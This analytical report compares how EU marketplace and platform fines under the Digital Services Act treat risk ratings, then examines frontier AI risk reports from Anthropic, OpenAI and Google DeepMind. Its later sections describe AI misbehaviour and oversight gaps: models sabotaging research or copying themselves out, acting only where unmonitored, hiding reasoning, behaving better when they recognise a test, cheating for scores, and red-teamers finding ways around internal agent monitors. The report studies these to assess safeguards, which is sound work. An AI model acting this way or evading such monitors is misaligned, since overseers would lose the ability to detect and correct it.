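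The Commission's conclusion that shoppers are "very likely to encounter illegal items on Temu" is also less precise than it sounds, because the likelihood depends on how many listings a shopper views. If 2% of a marketplace's listings were illegal and spread evenly, a shopper who viewed one listing would have a 2% chance of seeing an illegal one, while a shopper who viewed 200 would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. A company and a regulator could therefore agree on every fact and still rate the risk differently, with the company calling it low based on the first figure and the regulator calling it very high based on the second.

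These gaps would matter more if Temu had measured the problem itself. According to Retail Systems' *European Commission finds Temu in breach of DSA over illegal products*, the Commission had already called the assessment "inaccurate" in its preliminary findings and criticised it for relying on general industry information. Temu could have bought and tested a random sample of its own products, which might have shown that the Commission's chargers and toys were unrepresentative. Because it hadn't, it had little evidence to set against the test results.

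The fine also shows that a company can break the law through a poor assessment alone. The Commission only had to prove that Temu had not diligently identified, analysed and assessed the risks under Article 34, not that its safeguards were inadequate under Article 35.

Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, quotes the company's argument that the decision concerns its first DSA assessment and does not reflect its current systems. That is a fair reason not to treat the fine as a judgment of how safe Temu is now, but it is a weaker defence of the 2024 assessment, because later improvements cannot supply the evidence that assessment lacked.

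### What Temu has to do now

A company that the Commission finds in breach has to submit an action plan. The European Board for Digital Services, the body of national regulators, gives an opinion on the plan, and the Commission then decides whether to accept it. The Commission accepted Temu's plan on 26 October 2026.

The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu's plan has five measures. Temu will base its risk analysis on its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its safeguards reduce the risk. It will also assess the limits of its content moderation, whether its recommendation systems spread illegal goods, and how sellers use its features to promote potentially illegal listings.

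Temu has four months, until late February 2027, to carry out the plan. It must also produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026).

The metrics are the most useful part of the plan for checking a residual risk rating. Readers could judge whether a change to a safeguard helped if Temu reports how many illegal products shoppers saw before and after it, but not if Temu reports only how many listings it removed. The reported measures do not include an acceptance threshold, so Temu could measure the risk well and still decide for itself what counts as low.

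### AliExpress and the strength of its controls

The Commission opened its case against AliExpress in March 2024 and announced a fine of 550 million euros on 20 July 2026. It examined the company's 2023 and 2024 risk assessments. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) notes that the decision covers two separate duties, to assess risks and to mitigate them.

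*La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* sets out the Commission's findings on the assessments, which mostly concern what other companies call control strength. The Commission found that AliExpress had overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal products, had not properly considered whether it had enough moderators, and had failed to assess how its recommendation and advertising systems made the problem worse. In the Commission's tests, AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products to shoppers before removing them.

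AliExpress also relied on a single quantitative indicator, which did not adequately measure how well moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or coming back in a similar form. The published account does not name the indicator, but an invented example shows how one number can be misleading. Suppose a marketplace's filter flags 10,000 illegal listings and moderators remove 9,000 of them, a removal rate of 90%. If the filter missed another 40,000, the moderators have removed 18% of all illegal listings. If sellers then repost half of the removed listings under new names, the number of illegal listings has fallen by 9%.

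The findings on mitigation suggest that AliExpress's controls did have weaknesses of this kind:

- Illegal products stayed online for several weeks even after AliExpress had detected them.
- Shops could remain active after AliExpress had penalised them for selling illegal products.
- Sellers could avoid stricter checks by putting a product in the wrong category, and AliExpress did not have enough staff to catch them.
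- Sellers easily got around a system that was supposed to require a brand's authorisation, and they listed many counterfeits.

Finding that penalised shops are still trading is stronger evidence against a control score than the Temu purchases would be, because it shows that a particular safeguard did not work as AliExpress had described it. A test purchase shows that an unsafe charger is on sale but not which safeguard failed. A risk assessment that gave the penalty policy full credit would have been wrong about that policy, whatever the overall level of risk.

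The Commission, like FTI in its audit of X, wanted the company to show that its controls reduced harm, not just that they existed. FTI could only make recommendations, but the Commission could fine the company and threaten further payments.

AliExpress called the decision disproportionate. In a statement quoted in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), it said the fine ignored its "sound risk management framework" and proactive improvements. But a sound framework would not answer the Commission's main findings, because a company with a well-organised process can still base its assessment on an inflated estimate of how well its moderation system works.

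The Commission was unsympathetic to the idea that some illegal products are inevitable on a very large marketplace. In the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, says that "scale is not an excuse". But Article 35 only requires a company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, not to remove every illegal listing. The case against AliExpress is convincing because several of the faults look fixable even on a very large service. Closing a shop that has already broken the rules, for example, does not require perfect detection.

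The Commission did not define either duty as meeting a target, such as a maximum share of illegal listings. It took into account, in AliExpress's favour, that the DSA is a new law, and Jahangir infers from this that later fines could be higher.

### Appeals and deadlines

DW reported that AliExpress planned to appeal. Temu said only that it was reviewing the decision and considering its options. The press has not reported a court filing by either company.

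An appeal could clarify how much freedom companies have to rate their own risks. A court might have to decide, for example, whether an assessment that turns out to be badly wrong can still be diligent, or whether a company must always test its own products. The press releases do not settle either question, because the Commission found several faults in each assessment and did not say which faults alone would have been enough for a breach.

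AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit its action plan. The Board then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide. If AliExpress used all its time, a decision should come by about 20 December.

X's case shows that the Board and the Commission can disagree about an action plan. After the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the Board was concerned that parts of X's plan were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it. The plan covers X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its risk scores.

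AliExpress had already made legally binding commitments in June 2025 to settle other parts of its case. They require it to report to an independent trustee, who reports to the Commission every year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission pursued the complaint about AliExpress's risk assessments separately.

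### Why marketplaces came first

Risks are easier to test for on marketplaces than on social media. A laboratory can check whether a charger meets a safety standard, and the company can hardly dismiss a failed test as a matter of opinion. There is no comparable test for whether a recommendation algorithm has damaged civic discourse. The first two fines over risk assessments therefore concerned marketplaces, where the Commission could obtain relatively uncontroversial evidence.

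The decisions still give other platforms some idea of what the Commission expects. An assessment should use evidence from the service itself, examine how the service's design spreads harm, compare its moderators' capacity with their workload, and measure whether safeguards work. Most of this does not require a five-point scale, and even a detailed scale does not ensure that a platform does it.

### The cases against Meta, TikTok, Shein and X

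In its preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission applies similar reasoning to a harm that is harder to measure. datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* quotes the Commission's view that Meta did not adequately assess how its addictive design affects users' physical and mental well-being. According to the Commission, Meta did not consider features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations, and disregarded available information about how much time minors spend on the services at night.

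This objection concerns what Meta left out as well as how it used evidence. Bernard had noticed the same gap in Meta's 2024 reports. A residual rating for posts about suicide or self-harm could be accurate without covering the risk to a teenager who watches harmless videos until three in the morning.

The Commission also found that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, and that the tools do not meaningfully reduce use. It thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement. These findings are provisional, and Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission is separately investigating whether the recommendation systems draw minors into "rabbit holes" of similar content.

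TikTok faces a comparable provisional finding about addictive design, the one that led Slaughter and May to complain about self-incrimination. A newer finding against TikTok concerns minors' public accounts. In the passages datalawgy quotes, the Commission objects to how the service works and does not criticise TikTok's risk assessment. It wants TikTok to change the default settings and stop recommending minors' videos to strangers.

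The Commission opened proceedings against Shein, a third large marketplace, in February 2026. The proceedings cover illegal products, possible compulsive use of features such as points and rewards, and the transparency of recommendations. Jahangir reported that the case had not led to a fine by July.

X's €120 million fine did not settle whether its risk assessments were adequate. The European Commission hopes that better access to data will help researchers monitor the systemic risks on X (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). That could eventually make it easier for outsiders to check X's ratings, but the Commission has not said in that case whether "defined" controls should lower a High risk to Medium.

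### The Board's reports do not compare the ratings

The Commission's guidelines on particular subjects, including elections and the protection of minors, mainly recommend measures. The annual report by the European Board for Digital Services would be a natural place to compare the companies' ratings, because Article 35(2) requires the Board to identify and assess the most prominent and recurrent risks. The Board must also include best practices for reducing them.

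In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, published by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, Ann-Kathrin Watolla concludes that the Board's first report mostly summarised what companies and civil society had written. The Board did not examine how the companies assessed their risks or compare the results across services and countries. Watolla also found it hard to trace the Board's claims to particular sources.

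A comparison could have started with the severity scales that Watolla describes. In 2024, Snapchat used three levels and Pinterest four, while LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X used five. Google did not disclose a scale. Watolla also gives some of Meta's ratings for illegal content, on a scale where tier 5 is the highest.

| Risk | Facebook: inherent | Facebook: residual | Instagram: inherent | Instagram: residual |
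|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On Facebook, all three risks started in different tiers and ended in tier 2. Meta may have put its best controls where the risk was greatest, as Google says it does with its own. But a regulator would want to know why controls lowered the risk of child sexual abuse material by three tiers and the risk of intellectual property infringement by none.

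The last row is also odd because only Instagram's rating fell, although both services started in tier 2 for intellectual property and share most of their controls. Rounding could explain this. If Meta averaged several narrower scores, a small difference might have put the services on opposite sides of a tier boundary. Nobody can tell from the tiers alone, so it would help if the Board asked.

Watolla seems to misread the Board when she writes that it covered only risks that had already materialised and ignored foreseeable ones. As evidence, she quotes the Board's statement that its report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which is closer to the opposite of her claim. Her criticism that the Board did not compare the assessments does not depend on this reading.

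The second report, which the European Board for Digital Services (2026) adopted on 1 July, draws on the published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines. In it, the Board is more sceptical about safeguards. It warns that companies may widely adopt a measure because it is cheap or easy, and that a measure mentioned in a report may not reduce risk in practice. It gives screen-time tools as an example. The report also includes risks that companies had missed but several independent experts or civil society groups had identified.

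This is useful advice for anyone scoring controls, because it rules out crediting a safeguard just because every competitor has it. However, the Board states that nothing in its report is guidance on Articles 34 and 35 or an evaluation of whether any company complies. It again declines to name best practices, saying the law is still at an early stage. It also quotes companies without evaluating their approaches, as with Temu's explanation that traders outside the EU may not know EU product rules.

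The Board writes in one sentence of the second report that the existence of a systemic risk means a company must take measures to mitigate it. If so, a company cannot use a "low" residual rating as a reason to do nothing. Such a rating may still justify doing less, but the Board did not say how much less.

Future reports are supposed to draw on the Commission's enforcement to identify best practices. The second report covers assessments that companies had submitted by mid-February 2026, too early for the Temu and AliExpress decisions to influence them. The third report could use those decisions, for example by comparing how marketplaces measure the share of illegal products that shoppers see.

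### The UK's defined risk levels

The UK regulator Ofcom has given companies more help with the ratings. Its guidance under the Online Safety Act, published in December 2024, asks services to rate their risk for each kind of illegal content as high, medium, low or negligible, and describes what a service at each level is likely to look like. The factors to consider include evidence that the harm occurs on the service, features that make it more likely, and the number of users it could affect.

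These descriptions give a regulator something to compare the rating with, although the rating is still a judgement because staff have to weigh the evidence. If a service has good evidence that a harm is common and still rates it low, Ofcom can point to its own description of "low", whereas the Commission would have to start with what the company meant by the word.

In the UK, Ofcom's codes of practice recommend additional measures for services with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm. A service can therefore save money by rating a risk "low" instead of "medium", which gives it a stronger reason to underrate its risks than the DSA does. Defined levels make a low rating easier to challenge, but only if the regulator checks the evidence behind the rating, as the Commission did when it had chargers and toys from Temu tested.

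## Do frontier AI risk reports face the same scoring problems?

Frontier AI risk reports share most of the scoring problems of the DSA reports. Developers of the most capable AI models choose their own rating words, publish no boundary between "very low" and "low", and judge how well their own safeguards work. The risks are also harder to score, because the catastrophes the reports assess have never happened. But developers can test a model with its safeguards switched off, which platforms can't do with a whole service. One developer, Anthropic, has also corrected a published rating after finding that a safeguard was not running on part of its traffic.

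### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act has its own systemic risk duties for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. These companies can use the European Commission's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe risks, and its lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic risk duties.

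Companies that sign the code estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, the same two factors that the DSA names. They may express the result as a single word such as "moderate", a matrix, or percentages paired with damage in euros. A company can therefore follow the code by using a label as vague as any in the platform reports.

The code is much stricter than the DSA about what happens next. For each risk, the company has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For hacking, tier 1 might be a model that finds known flaws in software, tier 2 one that finds new flaws, and tier 3 one that breaks into a well-defended network without help. The company describes which safeguards each tier requires and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go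 ahead, a rule the DSA lacks. It has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that fixing the criteria in advance at least prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This is only partly true, because companies can update their frameworks, although they have to log and explain each change.

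The code also requires a safety margin for errors in the assessment. Companies have to account for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that attackers get around, and possibly the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. A company that had to correct an earlier rating should presumably set a larger margin the next time.

Two other requirements address gaps in the platform reports. A company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. It must also compare the risk that remains with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, much as DSA reports compare residual and inherent risk. But companies send these reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so the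 public may see less than it does under the DSA.

Hacker and colleagues compare the DSA with the AI Act and conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, so it could overlook a smaller AI system deeply integrated into critical infrastructure. They also report a criticism that the AI Act's duties may amount to "risk theatre", which looks like strong governance but leaves it unclear which risks count. Their comparison covers how the laws define risk. The parallels below between the companies' ratings come from this report's own comparison of the documents.

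### The words that developers use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes ratings that closely resemble the platforms' residual ratings. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issues a risk report every three to six months and analyses residual risk, which it calls "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". The first report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. Two commentaries, rud.is (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* on thezvi, give the ratings from the second, which came out in August.

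| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" | "Low", with less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons of known types | "Very low but not negligible" (later corrected to "low") | "Low" |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | "Low", with substantial uncertainty |

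*Misaligned* here means, roughly, that a model acts in ways that a fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable, or that conflict with the principles Anthropic set for it.

Anthropic explains each rating at length, but Mowshowitz found no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the misalignment risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, in an update for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", but higher than before. It raised the rating to "low" in August. After the April update, nobody outside the company could tell how close the risk was to the next label.

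A "low" rating in these reports also means something different from a "low" rating in a platform's report. X gave that label to copyright infringement, which happened on its service every day, while Anthropic gives it to catastrophes that could kill millions of people. In Anthropic's reports the word mostly describes likelihood, because the harm would be enormous in every case.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved towards rating what a model can do. Under OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023), staff rated models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" before and after safeguards, and the company would release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. This was very close to the platforms' method, but with an acceptance threshold. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI kept only two levels, "High" and "Critical", and applied them to capabilities. If a model reaches "High",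 OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) similarly sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. Outsiders can test a claim about capabilities more easily than a risk rating of "low", but these thresholds do not produce a residual risk rating.

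The choice of categories is a problem here too. Anthropic has no rating for offensive hacking, although rud.is found that cybersecurity accounted for more of the changes in the August report than any other topic. TikTok had a similar gap when it assessed election misinformation but not networks of fake accounts. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to cover legal requirements that fall outside its own list of threats.

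### One rating in the DSA's terms

The August rating for misalignment is a useful example because Anthropic broke it into parts that correspond closely to likelihood, severity and control strength. The table is based on Mowshowitz's account, except for the severity, which comes from the February report.

| Step | Anthropic's case |
|---|---|
| Threat | An AI model with wide access inside an AI company or a government misuses it, for example by distorting safety research, planting flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers |
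| Severity | A large increase, such as 50% or more, in the likelihood of a global catastrophe |
| Likelihood | Known misalignment occurs but does little catastrophic harm. Severe misalignment that shows up in most uses, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Expected harm from the kind that appears only in particular situations is "low", with less confidence |
| Credit for safeguards | Monitoring and other safeguards are "likely" to stop catastrophic harm from the first and third kinds, and "somewhat likely" to stop it from the second |
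| What remains | "Low" |

For each of the three kinds of misalignment, Anthropic's formula is:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

This is sounder than X's formula, because it makes sense to multiply probabilities and shares but not grades. But Anthropic gave most of the values in words instead of numbers. Suppose safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to stop the harm stop 60% of it and miss 40%. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.5% will put the chance of unnoticed misalignment doing unmitigated harm at 1 in 500, while one who takes it to mean 5% will get 1 in 50. Both readings are reasonable, and results that differ tenfold could easily get different labels.

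Mowshowitz also found a problem with the total. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" and that it chose "low" because of greater uncertainty. But it had rated the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and a total can't be lower than one of its parts, so the total had to be at least "low".

The credit given to safeguards depends heavily on monitoring, which Anthropic described in much more detail than X did. Anthropic disclosed which AI models watch its internal traffic and what share of it they check. A second filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records a week.

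Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to try repeatedly to do serious damage, so the monitors would probably catch it at least once. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being detected, a model that tries ten times will escape notice only 0.6% of the time. But a model that always acts where there is no monitoring will escape every time. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring, so the calculation may not apply to the most dangerous models.

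Anthropic is fairly clear about what evidence would have changed the rating. Most of its case assumes that its models are not good at hiding their reasoning and actions from its checks, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were wrong. There is already some evidence against the assumption. Developers watch a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but if they also reward the model for how that reasoning looks, it may learn to hide those signs. Anthropic found that it had accidentally let the reasoning influence rewards in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it believes this made the model harder to monitor.

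The rating rose because of other evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after failures at OpenAI. These incidents caused no catastrophe, but they weaken the claim that monitors would notice a model misbehaving. Anthropic did not state in advance how many such incidents would move the rating by one step.

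### The February rating that Anthropic corrected

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude would help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". One of the main safeguards was a set of classifiers, filters that block dangerous exchanges in real time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months. Mowshowitz adds that about 50,000 people took part and that the filters did not run because a label marked the traffic as internal.

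Anthropic disclosed in August that it had credited its classifiers with covering traffic they never checked, and it changed the February rating to "low". AliExpress similarly overestimated how well its moderation worked, but a regulator had to establish that.

The correction supports basing ratings on specific safeguards. Anthropic could discover its error because it had described what the classifiers did. A grade for documentation, such as X's "managed", would have been harder to contradict. But the February rating was wrong on the day Anthropic published it, which shows that a confident label guarantees little. The contractors were probably not trying to build weapons, and the more serious concern is that similar gaps may exist.

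### What developers can test

An AI developer can observe part of its baseline. The EU code requires companies to give outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Anyone with such a version can ask it for dangerous help and compare its answers with the public version's, which directly measures what the safeguards add.

These tests show what a model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how many would succeed, and what damage they would do. Nobody has observed those figures, just as nobody has observed how many scams a platform would have without moderation. A platform can't switch off its safeguards to find out what they prevent, as a developer can, but it could measure the harm that remains by sampling what users see. For catastrophic harm, a developer has no outcomes to sample.

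The absence of past catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were the same every year, four years without a catastrophe would only rule out a yearly chance above about 53%, at 95% confidence. Nobody thinks the true figure is close to that high, but the case for a lower one has to come from arguments about how a catastrophe would happen. The risk also changes with each new model, so even a long record would apply only partly to the next model.

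Unlike a counterfeit medicine, a model can also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. In an experiment that Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for higher scores. It cheated significantly less when researchers presented the task as a test of cheating, and its reasoning often showed that it was behaving well because the test called for it. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a low estimate of misalignment may partly reflect its ability to recognise tests.

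For capabilities, developers can at least commit in advance to a testable threshold, a kind of commitment that the platforms' reports lack. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly helps double the pace of AI progress. In one of its tests, models try to find the causes of problems that its staff have already solved. Its unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace the staff.

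The test still involves a good deal of judgement, because somebody had to decide that scoring 85% on past problems is equivalent to doing the whole job. rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have become too easy to show further progress. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its policy's change log that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

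### Pressure to report an acceptable risk

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy give final approval to each risk report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They also decide what the company develops and releases. If Anthropic judged the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and went ahead partly because its own contribution was small, it would have to analyse its competitors and explain its advocacy. If that argument played a major role in the decision, its board and an oversight trust would also have to approve the report. These checks are sensible, but the extra work gives the company a reason to rate the risk "medium" instead, much as extra duties do under the UK's Online Safety Act.

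The policy contains no level of risk at which Anthropic must always stop. An earlier version committed the company to keeping its risks acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that paused alone could leave AI development to careless ones. It now explains whether the benefits of its work justify the risks, and in February it concluded that they did. That argument may be right, but a company that depends on selling AI is badly placed to judge it. Anthropic concedes in the policy that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

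Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised the one for new types of weapons in May. Mowshowitz thinks the new weapons threshold is narrower, because it covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. He expects any leading developer to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act if a model is plainly dangerous but hasn't crossed a threshold. If he is right, the thresholds matter less than the judgement of the people applying them. Some changes are reasonable, since the first thresholds were vague and people are still learning what to measure. The EU code's requirement to explain each change seems better than forbidding changes.

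Some evidence also suggests that developers don't always choose the flattering answer. Anthropic raised its ratings and published several embarrassing mistakes that it could probably have kept quiet. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, although Mowshowitz points out that the model may just be specialised for internal work. X's two High ratings were similar evidence for platforms. In both cases, outsiders can see the bad news that the company chose to report but can't tell whether it left any out.

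### Putting numbers on AI risk

Some attempts to quantify AI risk break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's figures for new types of biological weapons. For each group capable of such an attack, Anthropic put the chance of a serious attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10% each. If an attempt succeeds, Anthropic put the chance that the weapon gets used, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade.

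Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for one group, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz cites overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the same figures would give for ten groups.

The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic writes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a new weapon could be at least ten times worse. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, expected damage ranges from about $1 billion to $400 billion a year. These figures seem to cover the whole threat, not only what Anthropic's models add to it. Still, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" is a mild description of a threat whose expected damage might be that large.

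Mowshowitz considers several of the inputs too low. He thinks large states would be far more likely to make an attempt if they believed it could succeed, and that history suggests a higher chance of accidental release. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as a cautious upper estimate, because the true figure could lie outside the range if the model is wrong. Publishing numbers lets a critic replace one input and recalculate the result, which isn't possible with a rating such as "low".

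Another approach is to ask many experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue.

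Taken literally, these estimates would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely if the 18 risks were independent. The risks overlap a great deal, so the implied probability is lower, but it can't be below 10%.

On the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, an outcome is "catastrophic" if it involves more than a million deaths, at least about $100 billion of damage, or a harm such as a global loss of privacy. Experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. One hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so a catastrophe on this scale might be much milder than the ones Anthropic rates. The top level also extends beyond $10 trillion, so harms that differ more than a hundredfold in damage can get the same rating. Critics found the same fault in risk matrices.

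The survey covers AI from every developer and many more kinds of harm than Anthropic's "low" ratings do, so its results are compatible with those ratings. But it can't confirm them, because the experts have no more past catastrophes to learn from than the companies do, and they may agree partly because they read the same arguments. Surveys are more useful for finding out which risks experts consider most serious. In this one, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers were among the top five.

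### Outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025. It later examined the "very low" rating for automated research in the February 2026 report, with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument. This does not show that the risk was higher, since a poorly supported rating can still be correct. But METR checked whether the evidence justified a specific rating, which DSA auditors have rarely done. By August, Anthropic rated this risk "low".

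Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to assess the conclusions. The oversight trust can also request a review. It had not done so for the August report, although that report corrected an earlier rating and revealed a new model.

Outsiders can also test safeguards directly. According to Mowshowitz, a METR staff member looked for ways around Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use and found several new weaknesses. All were less severe than the ones Anthropic already knew about, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

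This kind of access can produce evidence about control strength that a written report can't. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring one important kind of training when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to that training for its most capable models. FTI, by contrast, could not interview the X staff it needed. The weakness of the AI arrangements is that each company agreed to them voluntarily and helped set their scope.

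Anthropic also plans a roughly yearly outside review of whether it follows its own policy, which it says will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could therefore pass the review even if it gave a "very low" rating that its evidence did not support.
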